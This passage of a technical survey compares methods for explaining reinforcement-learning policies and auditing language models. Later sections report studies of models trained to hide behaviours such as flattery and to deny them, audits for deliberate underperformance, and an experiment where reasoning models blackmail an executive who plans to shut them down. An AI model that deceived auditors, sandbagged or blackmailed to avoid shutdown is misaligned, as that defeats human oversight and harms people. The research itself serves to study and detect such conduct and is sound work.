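Recovering the return also doesn't show that the ranking helps a person understand the policy. In an Atari game, even a tenth of the ranked states may be hundreds of small grey images, and the pruned policy still uses the same network to choose its action in each. Neither Pouget and colleagues nor Levin and Chockler ran a user study, which both groups described as beyond the scope of their papers. Pouget and colleagues instead cite research on programmers who used fault localisation to find bugs.

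That research has had mixed results. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave graduate students two 30-minute debugging tasks, with or without a list of statements ranked by Tarantula. In the main experiment, with 24 students, the list made no significant difference to the average time on either task. But among the ten strongest students, those with the list fixed the easier bug in about 9 minutes, compared with 14.5 for those without it.

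Students jumped around the list instead of reading it in order. Ten clicked on the faulty statement, but nine of them kept using the tool for another ten minutes on average, so seeing the right line was rarely enough to understand the bug. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved one faulty statement from 7th place to 35th and another from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, though with five students in each group only a very large effect would have shown.

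Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) got a much more favourable result in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, a study of 36 professional developers and 16 real bugs. One group had lists with the fault in the top five, another had lists with it between sixth and tenth, and a third had no list.

| Group | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the top five | 98% | 11 minutes |
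| Fault in places six to ten | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

Pouget and colleagues cite this result as evidence that even "mediocre" tools help. But Xia and colleagues shuffled the statements and placed the fault near the top by hand, instead of running a fault-localisation formula. Their study therefore shows that a good list is useful, but not that Tarantula or Ochiai would produce one. Even their mediocre list had the fault among its first ten entries, so the result doesn't show that a ranking of policy decisions would help if the important one were in 200th place.

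De Souza, Lauretto and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization*, tested a real tool with 26 developers. Twelve found the bug with the tool and five without it. Those who found it with the tool took 22% less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool also led more developers to the faulty method and line, including some who never identified the bug. De Souza and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, all 20 people using a tool found the bug, compared with 7 of 20 without it. In the other, with 207 participants, ranked lists helped only when the fault was near the top and could slow people down.

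A policy is harder to debug than a program in one respect, because a neural network has no separate line for each state that a programmer could find and change. These studies still suggest that the top few entries in a ranking deserve the most care. About three quarters of the developers given lists in Xia and colleagues' study read the first five entries in order, but only a third kept to that order through the sixth. Pruned-policy curves restore states by the hundred, so they give almost no information about the first five.

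*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two other ways of explaining a policy on 124 non-experts, who were shown an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of what the agent attended to, one saw bars showing its predicted future rewards, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

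Studies of important states are closer to decision rankings. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with critical states, where one action is worth much more than the others. People who saw these states from two Pong policies, one trained for much longer, came to trust the policies appropriately. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) describes a stricter test, with 72 participants, of whether people take control from a policy in situations where its critical states suggest that it will choose wrongly. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to a gridworld agent and then compared its old and new policies. Demonstrations that emphasised the differences between the two helped them judge whether the update had improved the agent, especially when it had made the agent worse.

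These tests all require more than an opinion about the explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticizes the field for routinely leaving people out of its evaluations, or only asking them how confident they feel. To test a ranking of decisions, a study could show some participants the ten top-ranked states and others ten states chosen at random. All participants would then predict whether the agent succeeds when a particular decision is replaced, and new rollouts would be used to check their predictions.

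### Checks an analyst can run herself

*XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning, warns that relying too much on human judges can reward explanations for being persuasive. It focuses on fidelity (how well an explanation matches the policy) and stability (how little the explanation changes under small disturbances). An analyst can check both for a covariance ranking, and the easiest checks need no new rollouts.

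She can first test whether the method finds an important decision that she has planted in her records. She picks a state where 65% of rollouts pass whether the agent keeps the decision or replaces it. Among the rollouts that replaced it, she changes a random half of the passes to failures, so that keeping the decision now raises the pass rate by about 33 points. If 1,000 rollouts reached the state, the estimate should be nearly 9 standard errors from zero and the decision should rank high. If only 50 reached it, the estimate will be about 2 standard errors from zero, and she probably won't be able to tell the decision from others that scored high by chance. Repeating this with different effects and visit counts shows how large an effect must be for her suite to detect it. If the planted decision ranks at the bottom, she has probably reversed the sign of the score.

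Editing the records tests only the scoring. To test the abstraction too, she can choose a position where the default action differs from the policy's, and make the simulator end the run with zero reward if the agent takes any action there except the policy's. If the position ranks low despite plenty of visits, that suggests the abstraction has merged it with harmless ones. She can test a clustering method by planting a matching pair, like the lane change and the exit. The method fails if it doesn't put both in the same cluster.

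Shuffling the outcomes gives the opposite check, since a good method should then find no link between decisions and outcomes. The analyst keeps each rollout's record of kept and replaced decisions but randomly reassigns the returns among rollouts. She then rebuilds the ranking and tests its pruned policies. If they recover the return as fast as those from the original ranking, the original ranking's success doesn't come from such a link.

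Wong-II, which here subtracts failures from passes among the rollouts that kept the decision, would fail this check when recovery is measured by the number of states restored. If 65% of all rollouts pass, shuffling the outcomes gives a score of about 240 to a state whose decision was kept in 800 rollouts, and about 24 to one whose decision was kept in 80. The shuffled scores therefore rank states by how often they are visited, and restoring states in that order recovers the return after few restorations. Beating the shuffled ranking is only a minimum, because shuffling the outcomes also breaks the link between reaching a state and succeeding. A score that favours states near the goal could beat it without measuring any effect of the decisions, so she should also shuffle the kept and replaced marks within each state, as described earlier.

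To test stability, she needs another independent suite with the same settings. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and 50 rollouts reach each state, the standard error is about 18 points, so the estimated effects in the two suites will correlate at only about 0.24. With 1,000 rollouts per state, the correlation rises to about 0.86. Since people read only the top of the list, she should also count how many states appear in both top hundreds. Among 10,000 states, chance alone would produce about one shared state. If the overlap is close to that, the list is mostly noise, and she needs more rollouts or a coarser abstraction. A large overlap doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because a biased score can also be stable. Visit counts, for instance, hardly change from one suite to the next.

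Picking the best of several results tends to overstate how well a pruned policy performs, so the analyst tests it on fresh rollouts. She uses one batch of runs to choose the score for ranking states and the number of states to restore, then runs that single pruned policy again with new random starts. For comparison, she runs a policy with randomly chosen states restored, adjusted so that the original policy acts in the same share of steps. If the ranked policy's advantage disappears, it came from either the selection or the extra steps in which the original policy acted. With 50 runs and a pass rate of 90%, each estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and 400 runs reduce this to 1.5.

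Finally, she can repeat the ranking with another default action. She should test both rankings under both defaults, using four sets of pruned policies, to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the default. Suppose the ranking made with "repeat the previous action" recovers the return quickly under that default but does no better than a random order when the pruned policy takes random actions elsewhere. Then its top decisions matter only compared with repeating the previous action.

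## Comparison with gradients, internal weights and other black-box methods

A covariance ranking can pass all of these checks and still be the wrong tool, because another method may need less data or answer a question that can't be answered from rollouts. Saulières divides explanation methods into model-specific ones, which depend on a particular type of policy, and model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box. This common distinction doesn't help much in choosing a method. For example, StateMask and EDGE are both model-agnostic, and both are used to find the steps that determine a run's outcome, but StateMask needs an environment in which the analyst can override actions, while EDGE needs only logs.

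### Learning where random actions do no harm

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second neural network, the mask network, to take control away from the agent wherever this makes no difference to the return. At each step, the mask network takes the current state as input and either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. It is trained to keep the average return as close as possible to the original agent's while randomising at least a fixed share of the steps. A state's importance is the probability that the mask network leaves the agent in control there. In Pong, steps are most important when the ball approaches the agent's paddle and least important when it flies towards the opponent.

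Cheng and colleagues list observations and policy queries as the only access StateMask needs. But training it also requires running the agent in its environment with some of its actions overridden, so StateMask needs the same access as the covariance methods. Its advantage is that the mask network reads raw states, so nobody has to design a state abstraction, and the network can score states that came up once or never. However, the analyst has to train a second agent, which may settle on a poor solution, and the scores have no units or standard errors.

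The random action is never the agent's own choice, so on the narrow bridge randomising costs the full 60 points.

Across ten games, from CartPole to StarCraft II, the return of StateMask's masked agent differed from the original's by about 5% on average and 15% at worst. Cheng and colleagues then replaced each agent's actions with random ones during the stretch of steps that a method had ranked as most critical. The return changed more when StateMask chose the steps than when EDGE or either of two rankings based on value functions did. This test favours StateMask because it also learned its scores from the effects of random actions.

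They also attacked the agents at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, the agent's winning rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's steps and 63 with EDGE's. In Connect 4, it fell by 35 and 33 points, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 1.6, so StateMask's lead there may be due to chance. Retraining the agents using the critical steps raised winning rates by at most 2.4 points in the four games they tabulate.

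In a user study with 41 participants, 71% preferred StateMask's explanation of a nearly optimal agent, and 59% preferred its explanation of a weaker one. Participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so their answers don't show that anyone understood the agent better.

None of these comparisons includes a covariance or fault-localisation ranking, and Levin and Chockler did not test their clusters against a learned mask, so the published results don't show which approach ranks decisions better.

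A mask can also hide decisions that matter. If one decision adds 10 points to the return and another subtracts 10, the network can randomise both without changing the average return, so both look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Covariances with the return would show both effects, with opposite signs.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies StateMask's training. It assumes that in every state the policy's action is, on average, at least as good as a random one. Randomising actions then cannot raise the expected return, so the network can be trained to maximise the return, plus a bonus α for every step it randomises, instead of matching the original return. Its explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's, and training was considerably faster.

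The assumption fails where the policy makes mistakes. Suppose a car's policy swerves off the road in one state, where even a random action would be better. Randomising the action in that state raises the return and also earns the bonus, so the swerve gets the lowest importance, although it is the decision an engineer most wants to find. The StateMask experiments had already included a version that maximised the return, which gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained policies.

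The bonus also has to be small. An agent that wanders the 7×7 grid until time runs out collects up to 322 bonuses, while one that goes straight to the goal earns a reward of almost 1 and at most about 15 bonuses. Without discounting, any α above roughly 0.003 makes wandering earn more reward, and training then rewards the network for keeping the agent from reaching the goal.

RICE's main purpose is to improve a policy. After finding the critical states, it restarts training from a mixture of those states and ordinary starting positions. For this step, the analyst must be able to restore states from the middle of a run and change the policy's weights, but the explanation itself requires neither.

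*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the idea to several agents, which share records of where they have already tried random actions. Maliha and Hougen write that the method needs only observed states, actions and rewards. However, their algorithm starts with randomly initialised policies and trains them alongside the masks, so it produces new agents with explanations and cannot explain a finished policy supplied by someone else.

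The paper's main loss for the masks is smallest when the outputs average 0.5, which a network can achieve by outputting 0.5 for every state. Anything the masks learn about importance has to come from the extra terms for preserving the reward.

### Predicting the outcome from logs

An analyst who has only logs can still look for the steps that predict the final reward. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. The model treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly Gaussian, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair of values. With a common kernel, this covariance is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. With a length scale of 1, it is 0.61 for points one unit apart and 0.01 for points three units apart.

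EDGE uses a recurrent neural network to turn each step of each run into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process then gives every step a value, using a kernel that adds the similarity between two steps to the similarity between the runs that contain them. A linear regression predicts the final reward from these values, and EDGE takes the regression weight for each step as its importance.

The covariance in EDGE is therefore a modelling assumption about which steps should get similar values, whereas the counts of Pouget and colleagues give a measured effect. EDGE's weights measure only how much each step helps predict the reward. If the grid agent is still wandering at step 40, its reward will be low, so step 40 may get a large weight even if a decision at step 5 caused the wandering.

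The weights are also the same for every run, so a large weight for step 40 is easy to interpret only if step 40 plays a similar role each time. In the grid, the agent may reach the hole at step 6 in one run and step 12 in the next. Guo and colleagues describe a variant with separate weights for each run.

Computing time is another constraint. With 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, the full covariance matrix has 40 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the total number of steps. Guo and colleagues avoid this by summarising the data with a small set of representative points. With 1,000 points, the matrix to invert has a million entries.

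*AIRS*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, aims to explain single runs, for example to find out why one attempt at network intrusion failed. Its model predicts the final reward as a sum over steps of θ(*x*) × *g*(*x*), where *x* encodes the states up to that step and θ and *g* are neural networks. The analyst reads θ as the importance of the step. But doubling θ and halving *g* for some values of *x* leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine θ. The ranking of steps by importance therefore depends on whatever other constraints the training imposes.

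Such a ranking can still be useful for deciding what to check. With AIRS, Yu and colleagues found two bugs in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks, and Microsoft acknowledged both.

### Searching for the point where an action changes

STACHE, by Elashkin and Grumberg, searches for the region around a state in which the policy's action stays the same. It describes each state by separate factors, such as a position and a destination. Neighbouring states differ in one factor, either by one unit if it is a number or by a swap of one category for another. Starting from the state to be explained, the algorithm queries the policy on every neighbour, continues outward from those that get the same action, and stops at those that don't. The same-action states it reaches form the region, and the nearest states where it stops show the smallest changes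 that alter the action.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a task in which a taxi fetches a passenger. When the taxi was next to the passenger, a fully trained policy chose "pick up" in a region of only three states, which differed only in the destination. In another state, where the taxi still had to drive to the passenger, a half-trained policy drove the wrong way and its region contained a single state. The fully trained policy drove the right way there, and its region contained 125 states. A small region can thus reflect either precision or confusion, and the analyst has to know the task to tell which.

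STACHE needs only queries to the policy and no environment, but the policy must be deterministic and accept invented states. The states must also have few factors. One of the shrunken 252-pixel Atari images described earlier has about 500 images one step away, 127,000 at two steps and 21 million at three. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it finds the smallest changes, but even this search is feasible only if those changes are very few steps from the original state.

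*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) measured how access affects the time needed for this kind of explanation. The policy moves bicycles between five docking stations. One method learned from 500,000 logged steps to generate altered states in which the policy chooses a different action. It took about 16 hours to train and then less than a millisecond per explanation. Three others searched through the simulator, which the analyst had to be able to reset to intermediate states. They needed no training but took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation.

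The logged method saves time over the fastest search only after about 1,650 explanations. It also broke the rules of the task in 18% of cases, for example by giving a station more bicycles than it could hold. The searches never did, because they only visited states the simulator could produce.

### Action values

Many agents learn an action value *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. An analyst who can read these estimates can measure importance without new rollouts, for example by subtracting the average value over all actions from the highest value. McNamee and Chockler make the same comparison with a random action. On the bridge, the subtraction again gives 40 points, but it takes only one network evaluation, while estimating the gap from rollouts to within a standard error of 4 points takes about 1,000 rollouts.

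The gap also works for rare states, and for states where overriding the policy would be too risky. But it depends on accurate estimates of future reward, and Witty and colleagues found that an agent's network overestimated future reward after random actions had pushed the agent off course. Cheng and colleagues note that value networks also tend to give similar values to consecutive states, which makes it hard to identify the step that mattered. When they attacked the Pong agent at the steps with the largest gaps, its winning rate fell by 36 points, less than half the drop with StateMask.

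Ranking states by their value alone did far worse, with a drop of 0.4 points. A high value means the agent expects to do well, which is often true in states where any action would work.

Yu and colleagues also caution that a value is an average over many possible futures, so it may not explain why one particular run ended as it did. They add that developers sometimes release a policy without its value function, because the policy can act without it. PPO, the training method used for many of the agents above, learns values for states but not for actions, so the analyst would have to train an action-value network herself.

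### Saliency maps

Gradient saliency takes the derivative of an action's score with respect to every input and shows the result as a heat map. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map, however many pixels there are. The map shows only how the score responds to tiny changes, so it can be blank when an input is just above a threshold, such as a distance just above 10 metres for the controller that brakes below 10 metres.

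Other maps come from changing parts of the image or from training a network to produce them. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes VisionMask, which learns a separate map for each candidate action, so a viewer can compare what favours turning left with what favours going straight.

All these maps explain an action but not its consequences. A map might show that the hole strongly affects the grid agent's action at a step where any action would have done equally well. Some maps do not even explain the action. Guo and colleagues point out that many explanation methods applied after training are easy to manipulate, or produce explanations that do not depend on the model. An analyst with access to the weights can check for the second problem by scrambling them, since a map that stays the same afterwards describes the image and not the policy.

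### Probes and changes to activations

Suppose the walls of the grid come in two colours and the agent acts the same whatever the colour. Random colour changes then have zero covariance with its actions and its return. The network may still represent the colour internally, which could matter if further training or a new environment made the agent respond to it. An analyst can check by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the colour from the network's activations. If the probe predicts the colour correctly on new images, the activations contain that information.

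A successful probe does not show that the policy uses the information, because early layers carry much of the image forward and a probe may recover almost anything visible in it. To test for use, the analyst has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. For example, she can compute the difference between the average activations for red walls and for blue walls, add it to the activations while the network runs, and see whether the agent acts differently. This is a random-replacement experiment on a quantity inside the network, and she can estimate its effect with the same covariance as before.

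*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies this kind of intervention to language models. The intervention often revealed substantial bias where changing the inputs had shown little. A second way of changing the inputs then confirmed the bias, so it was detectable from behaviour, but the first set of inputs had missed it. Access to activations helped the auditors see where their tests were too narrow.

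Interventions can also create behaviour that the model would never show on its own, because the altered activations may be unlike any that a real input produces. The next table lists the typical failures of each method, including this one.

| Method | What the analyst needs | What it returns | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for single decisions (Pouget and colleagues) | Resettable environment, control over actions | Ranking of decisions | Hundreds or thousands of rollouts | Misses decisions that matter only jointly |
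| Clusters (Levin and Chockler) | Resettable environment, control over actions | Groups of decisions | Rollouts for two suites, then a test of each group | Groups states that merely lie on the same route |
| StateMask, RICE | Resettable environment, control over actions | Importance of any state | Training a second network | Opposite effects cancel (StateMask), or harmful decisions rank low (RICE) |
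| EDGE | Logs of many runs | Steps that predict the outcome | Fitting a large statistical model | Steps that predict an outcome without affecting it |
| STACHE | Queries on invented states | Region with the same action, smallest change that alters it | One query per state searched | Too many states to search |
| Action-value gap | Action-value network | Estimated loss from a random action | One network evaluation per state | Wrong value estimates |
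| Gradient saliency | Gradients | Sensitivity of the action to every input | One backward pass per state | Blank near a threshold |
| Probe | Activations, labelled examples | Information the network represents | Labelling and training | Information the policy doesn't use |
| Activation intervention | Ability to change activations | Effect of an internal feature on behaviour | New runs for each feature | Behaviour that no real input would cause |

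### Investigators with different access to the same model

The clearest experiments on what internal access adds use language models rather than agents in games. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025). With only four teams, the value of access is hard to separate from the skill of the teams that had it.

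Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed without remembering the answer. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

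With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use internals, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model writes many varied plain-text openings, and the target model continues them outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a second model to help collect varied outputs.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by about 4 points. The worst tool was a vector meant to make the model more honest, which reduced success to 22.3% overall. Models often responded to it by admitting to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

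How much the tools that used activations helped depended on the hidden behaviour. In one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often name, and 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words. Two of the black-box tools reached 15. In models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, none of the tools that used activations helped, while the best black-box tool found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

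These results compare tools more than levels of access. Without the helper model, the same black-box techniques did no better than chat, at about 35%. An auditor with the weights can also use every black-box tool, so having the weights cannot reduce what she is able to find. She can only lose time by examining them, and a more capable investigator might lose less. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clearer traces inside it than ordinary training does.

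An auditor can't use two of these black-box tools if the developer offers only a chat interface. The best tool sends the model raw text without the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and another writes the beginning of the model's answer.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied another game, about models that deliberately underperform on tests. They found that probes did better than black-box methods but raised false alarms, and that being able to train the models helped most.

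The most direct comparison gives the same investigator the same model twice, once with the weights and once without. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models that it could query but not inspect. In a secondary condition, it repeated the audit for two neural networks with their weights available. However, the planted flaws were in the tool that passed on the predictions, not in the weights, and these two networks had none. The condition can therefore test whether weights help the auditor describe a sound model, but not whether they help it find a planted flaw.

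### Weights and training data

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, treats searches of the training data as a separate branch of auditing, alongside black-box and white-box techniques. Discussions of internal access often group the training data with the weights, but the data show what a developer taught a model, which can differ from what the model learned and stored in its weights.

In CoinRun, for example, an analyst who saw the training levels would notice that the coin was always in the same place and would know to move it. She would have difficulty getting this idea from the weights, and would not get it from covariances over the original levels either. But she would still have to run the agent to find out whether it had learned to go to the coin or to go right.

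The AuditBench results also suggest that black-box tools partly detect traces of the training data. When Sheshadri and colleagues had the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations presumably had. The plain-text tool succeeded most often on models trained on documents, reaching 87% for those given the weaker training against confession. For models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than about 2 points.

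An auditor with the training data could have searched it for such documents directly. An experiment to measure how much each kind of access helps would need four conditions: weights only, training data only, both, and neither. Without the two single-access conditions, success by investigators who had both would not show which one they needed.

### Choosing a method

Covariance is enough when the analyst wants to know which decisions change the return, can override actions safely, and sees the important states often enough to estimate their effects. She would still need rollouts even if she had access to the weights. If states rarely recur and no good abstraction exists, a learned mask works better, and she can confirm its top entries with random replacements. If she has only logs, she can use EDGE or AIRS to suggest candidates, but she cannot establish that they are causes.

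Gradients are worth requesting for finding how an action depends on many inputs. For a shrunken Atari image, a linear fit needs 253 queries, which take a quarter of a second at a millisecond each, so gradients would save little time. A common full-size Atari input has four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. At the same speed, the fit takes 28 seconds per state and almost eight hours for 1,000 states, while gradients need only 1,000 backward passes.

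When the response is the return, policy gradients give the same saving only if the simulator also supplies derivatives. *Dimensionality Reduction and Prioritized Exploration for Policy Search* (Memmel, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem in training robots by randomly changing a policy's parameters, where the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of parameters. Its method needs fewer samples because it concentrates on parameters whose values are correlated with the return. An analyst without a differentiable simulator can likewise run a small first suite to find the actions that seem to matter, then use the remaining rollouts to study those.

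Only a policy's internals can show whether it represents something it does not act on, or how it computes an action that another policy would compute differently. Internals can also suggest inputs to test when a suspected behaviour has not yet appeared, although this search may also miss a carefully hidden trigger. When a probe or an altered activation points to a problem, the analyst should look for a real input that produces it, since a problem that no input can trigger may be an artefact of the method.

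## Language models acting as agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a web search or a refund function, and adds the results to the model's input before it generates more text. The model is then the policy, and a decision is a sentence of reasoning, a tool call or a message to another agent.

Two rollouts of a language model agent almost never reach the same state, because the state includes every word written so far. Ranking recurring states therefore requires first grouping the steps by meaning. There is also no obvious default action to substitute for a step. Deleting a step leaves a text that the model would not have produced, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deletion for this reason. Analysts usually resample instead. They cut the transcript just before the step, and the model writes a new step and continues to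 the end.

Resampling a step still replaces it at random. Once the earlier text is fixed, the next step depends only on the model's random sampling, so the covariance between repeating the original step and the outcome gives the step's effect, as it does for a kept decision. But the analyst no longer controls how often the step is replaced. If the model repeats the original step in 95 of 100 resamples, only five continuations show what happens without it, and their success rate has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points.

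### Resampling a chain of reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled the reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writes before it answers. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. These 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, they generated 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only rollouts whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, according to a sentence-similarity model. The sentence's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers with and without it.

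This score compares outcomes rather than estimating a covariance, and it has no sign to show the direction of a sentence's effect. If the model is right half the time without a sentence, the score is 0.51 whether the sentence raises that to 90% or lowers it to 10%. Chance also adds to the score. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence that makes no difference would still score about 0.01 on average.

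Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it began converting the number to decimal in its 13th sentence. From there, far more continuations reached the correct answer of 19. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the useful calculation.

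Bogdan and colleagues also measured importance from the model's attention, the internal weights that set how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one. The correlations with the resampling scores were only about 0.2, so the methods agree weakly at best.

### What 5,000 continuations buy

Resampling each step of a 50-step agent run 100 times requires 5,000 continuations. Each continuation covers about half of the run on average, for a total of about 127,500 steps, or 71 hours at two seconds per step if they run one after another. Even then, each step's estimated success rate has a standard error of about 0.05 when the rate is near one half.

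The change in success rate from just before a step to just after it has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 steps, only changes of about 23 points or more would be statistically significant. An analyst could start with every fifth step and then examine the steps within the interval that has the largest change. This would take about 1,400 continuations, but it would miss steps whose effects cancel within an interval.

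This change also understates the importance of steps that the model nearly always takes. If the model would choose the same step 90% of the time, resampling a step that raises the success rate by 50 points changes the rate by only 5 points. Discarding resamples with the same meaning, as Bogdan and colleagues do, recovers the 50-point difference but leaves few rollouts for measuring it.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compares the continuations with the original failed run instead. Suppose a run has three steps and fails only if step 2 goes wrong, which happens half the time. Resampling step 1 means step 2 is resampled too, so half of the continuations succeed and step 1 appears to matter. Shah blames the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which correctly picks step 2. Comparing success rates before and after each step gives the same answer directly, since the rate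 stays at 50% across step 1 and falls to zero across step 2. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers.

A success rate that rises along a run can also reflect extra computation. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from points in a reasoning trace with starting over with the same total budget. In 177 of 178 cases, the trace contained nothing that a fresh start could not match.

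### Ideas that return and reasons that go unwritten

If we remove a sentence from a model's output, the model may write the same idea a few lines later, which hides the sentence's effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample each time the idea returns, until it no longer appears. Pouget and colleagues similarly keep a decision replaced for a whole rollout. However, if the comparison excludes rollouts where the idea keeps returning, the remaining rollouts may differ in other ways too.

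Macar and colleagues applied this to four reasoning models, each acting as an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. From traces that ended in blackmail, they ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their absence barely changed what the model did. Removing plans changed its behavior more. They caution that self-preservation may still play a part, because the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model.

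The source of the replacement text also matters. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while sentences of similar meaning that the model itself generated at the same point sometimes eliminated it. An analyst who tried only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence.

In other cases, the model's reasoning doesn't mention what caused its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied progressively longer portions of each into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added more sentences. Ranking the sentences by their effect on the answer would reveal many small effects but not their common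 cause, which an analyst could find by removing the hint from the input.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows that the text's influence also depends on how strongly the model already favors an action. Adding a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice action was correct always changed the preferred action if the model had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, but did so only 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more.

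### Grouping steps by meaning

To estimate effects across many runs, an analyst has to decide which steps count as the same. Macar and colleagues did this for a small model, Qwen3-8B, that decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and applicant name, resampled once from every sentence, and sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning. A group's effect is the average change in the rate of "yes" decisions when the model writes a sentence from that group.

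One resample gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but the average over 1,000 independent sentences would have a standard error of about 2 points. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified made the model much more likely to answer "no". The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A covariance computed from ordinary logs would have ranked that sentence near the top.

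Macar and colleagues also ran a regression on ordinary traces, with the groups of sentences that appeared in each trace as predictors. It attributed 77.5% of the difference in decisions between a Black woman's name and a White man's name to the sentences. Because this estimate uses covariances without resampling, it cannot separate sentences that shift the decision from those that merely report it.

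### Fault localisation over repeated runs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts identified these steps by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When language models read the same logs, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

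*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies fault-localisation scores to this benchmark with a method called FAMAS. FAMAS reruns each failed task 20 times and uses a language model to group steps by agent, action and resulting state. It then scores each step by how often that step occurs in failed and successful runs, adjusting for repeated steps and for how active each agent is.

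| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Best language-model reader for each column, given the task's correct answer | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Tarantula on the repeated runs | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ochiai on the repeated runs | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

Tarantula does badly because it gives the same maximum score to every step that occurs only in failed runs, and Ge and colleagues count ties as errors. FAMAS takes 105 minutes per failure on average.

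FAMAS is the most similar to the methods for game-playing policies, since its counts also determine a covariance, in this case between whether a step occurs and whether the run fails. But it doesn't replace any steps, so its scores can mislead in the same way as logs. If the agent apologises in exactly the runs that a bad search has ruined, the search and the apology get the same counts. FAMAS also includes the resulting state when it groups steps, which is another problem because a group such as "search that returned the wrong page" is partly defined by something having gone wrong.

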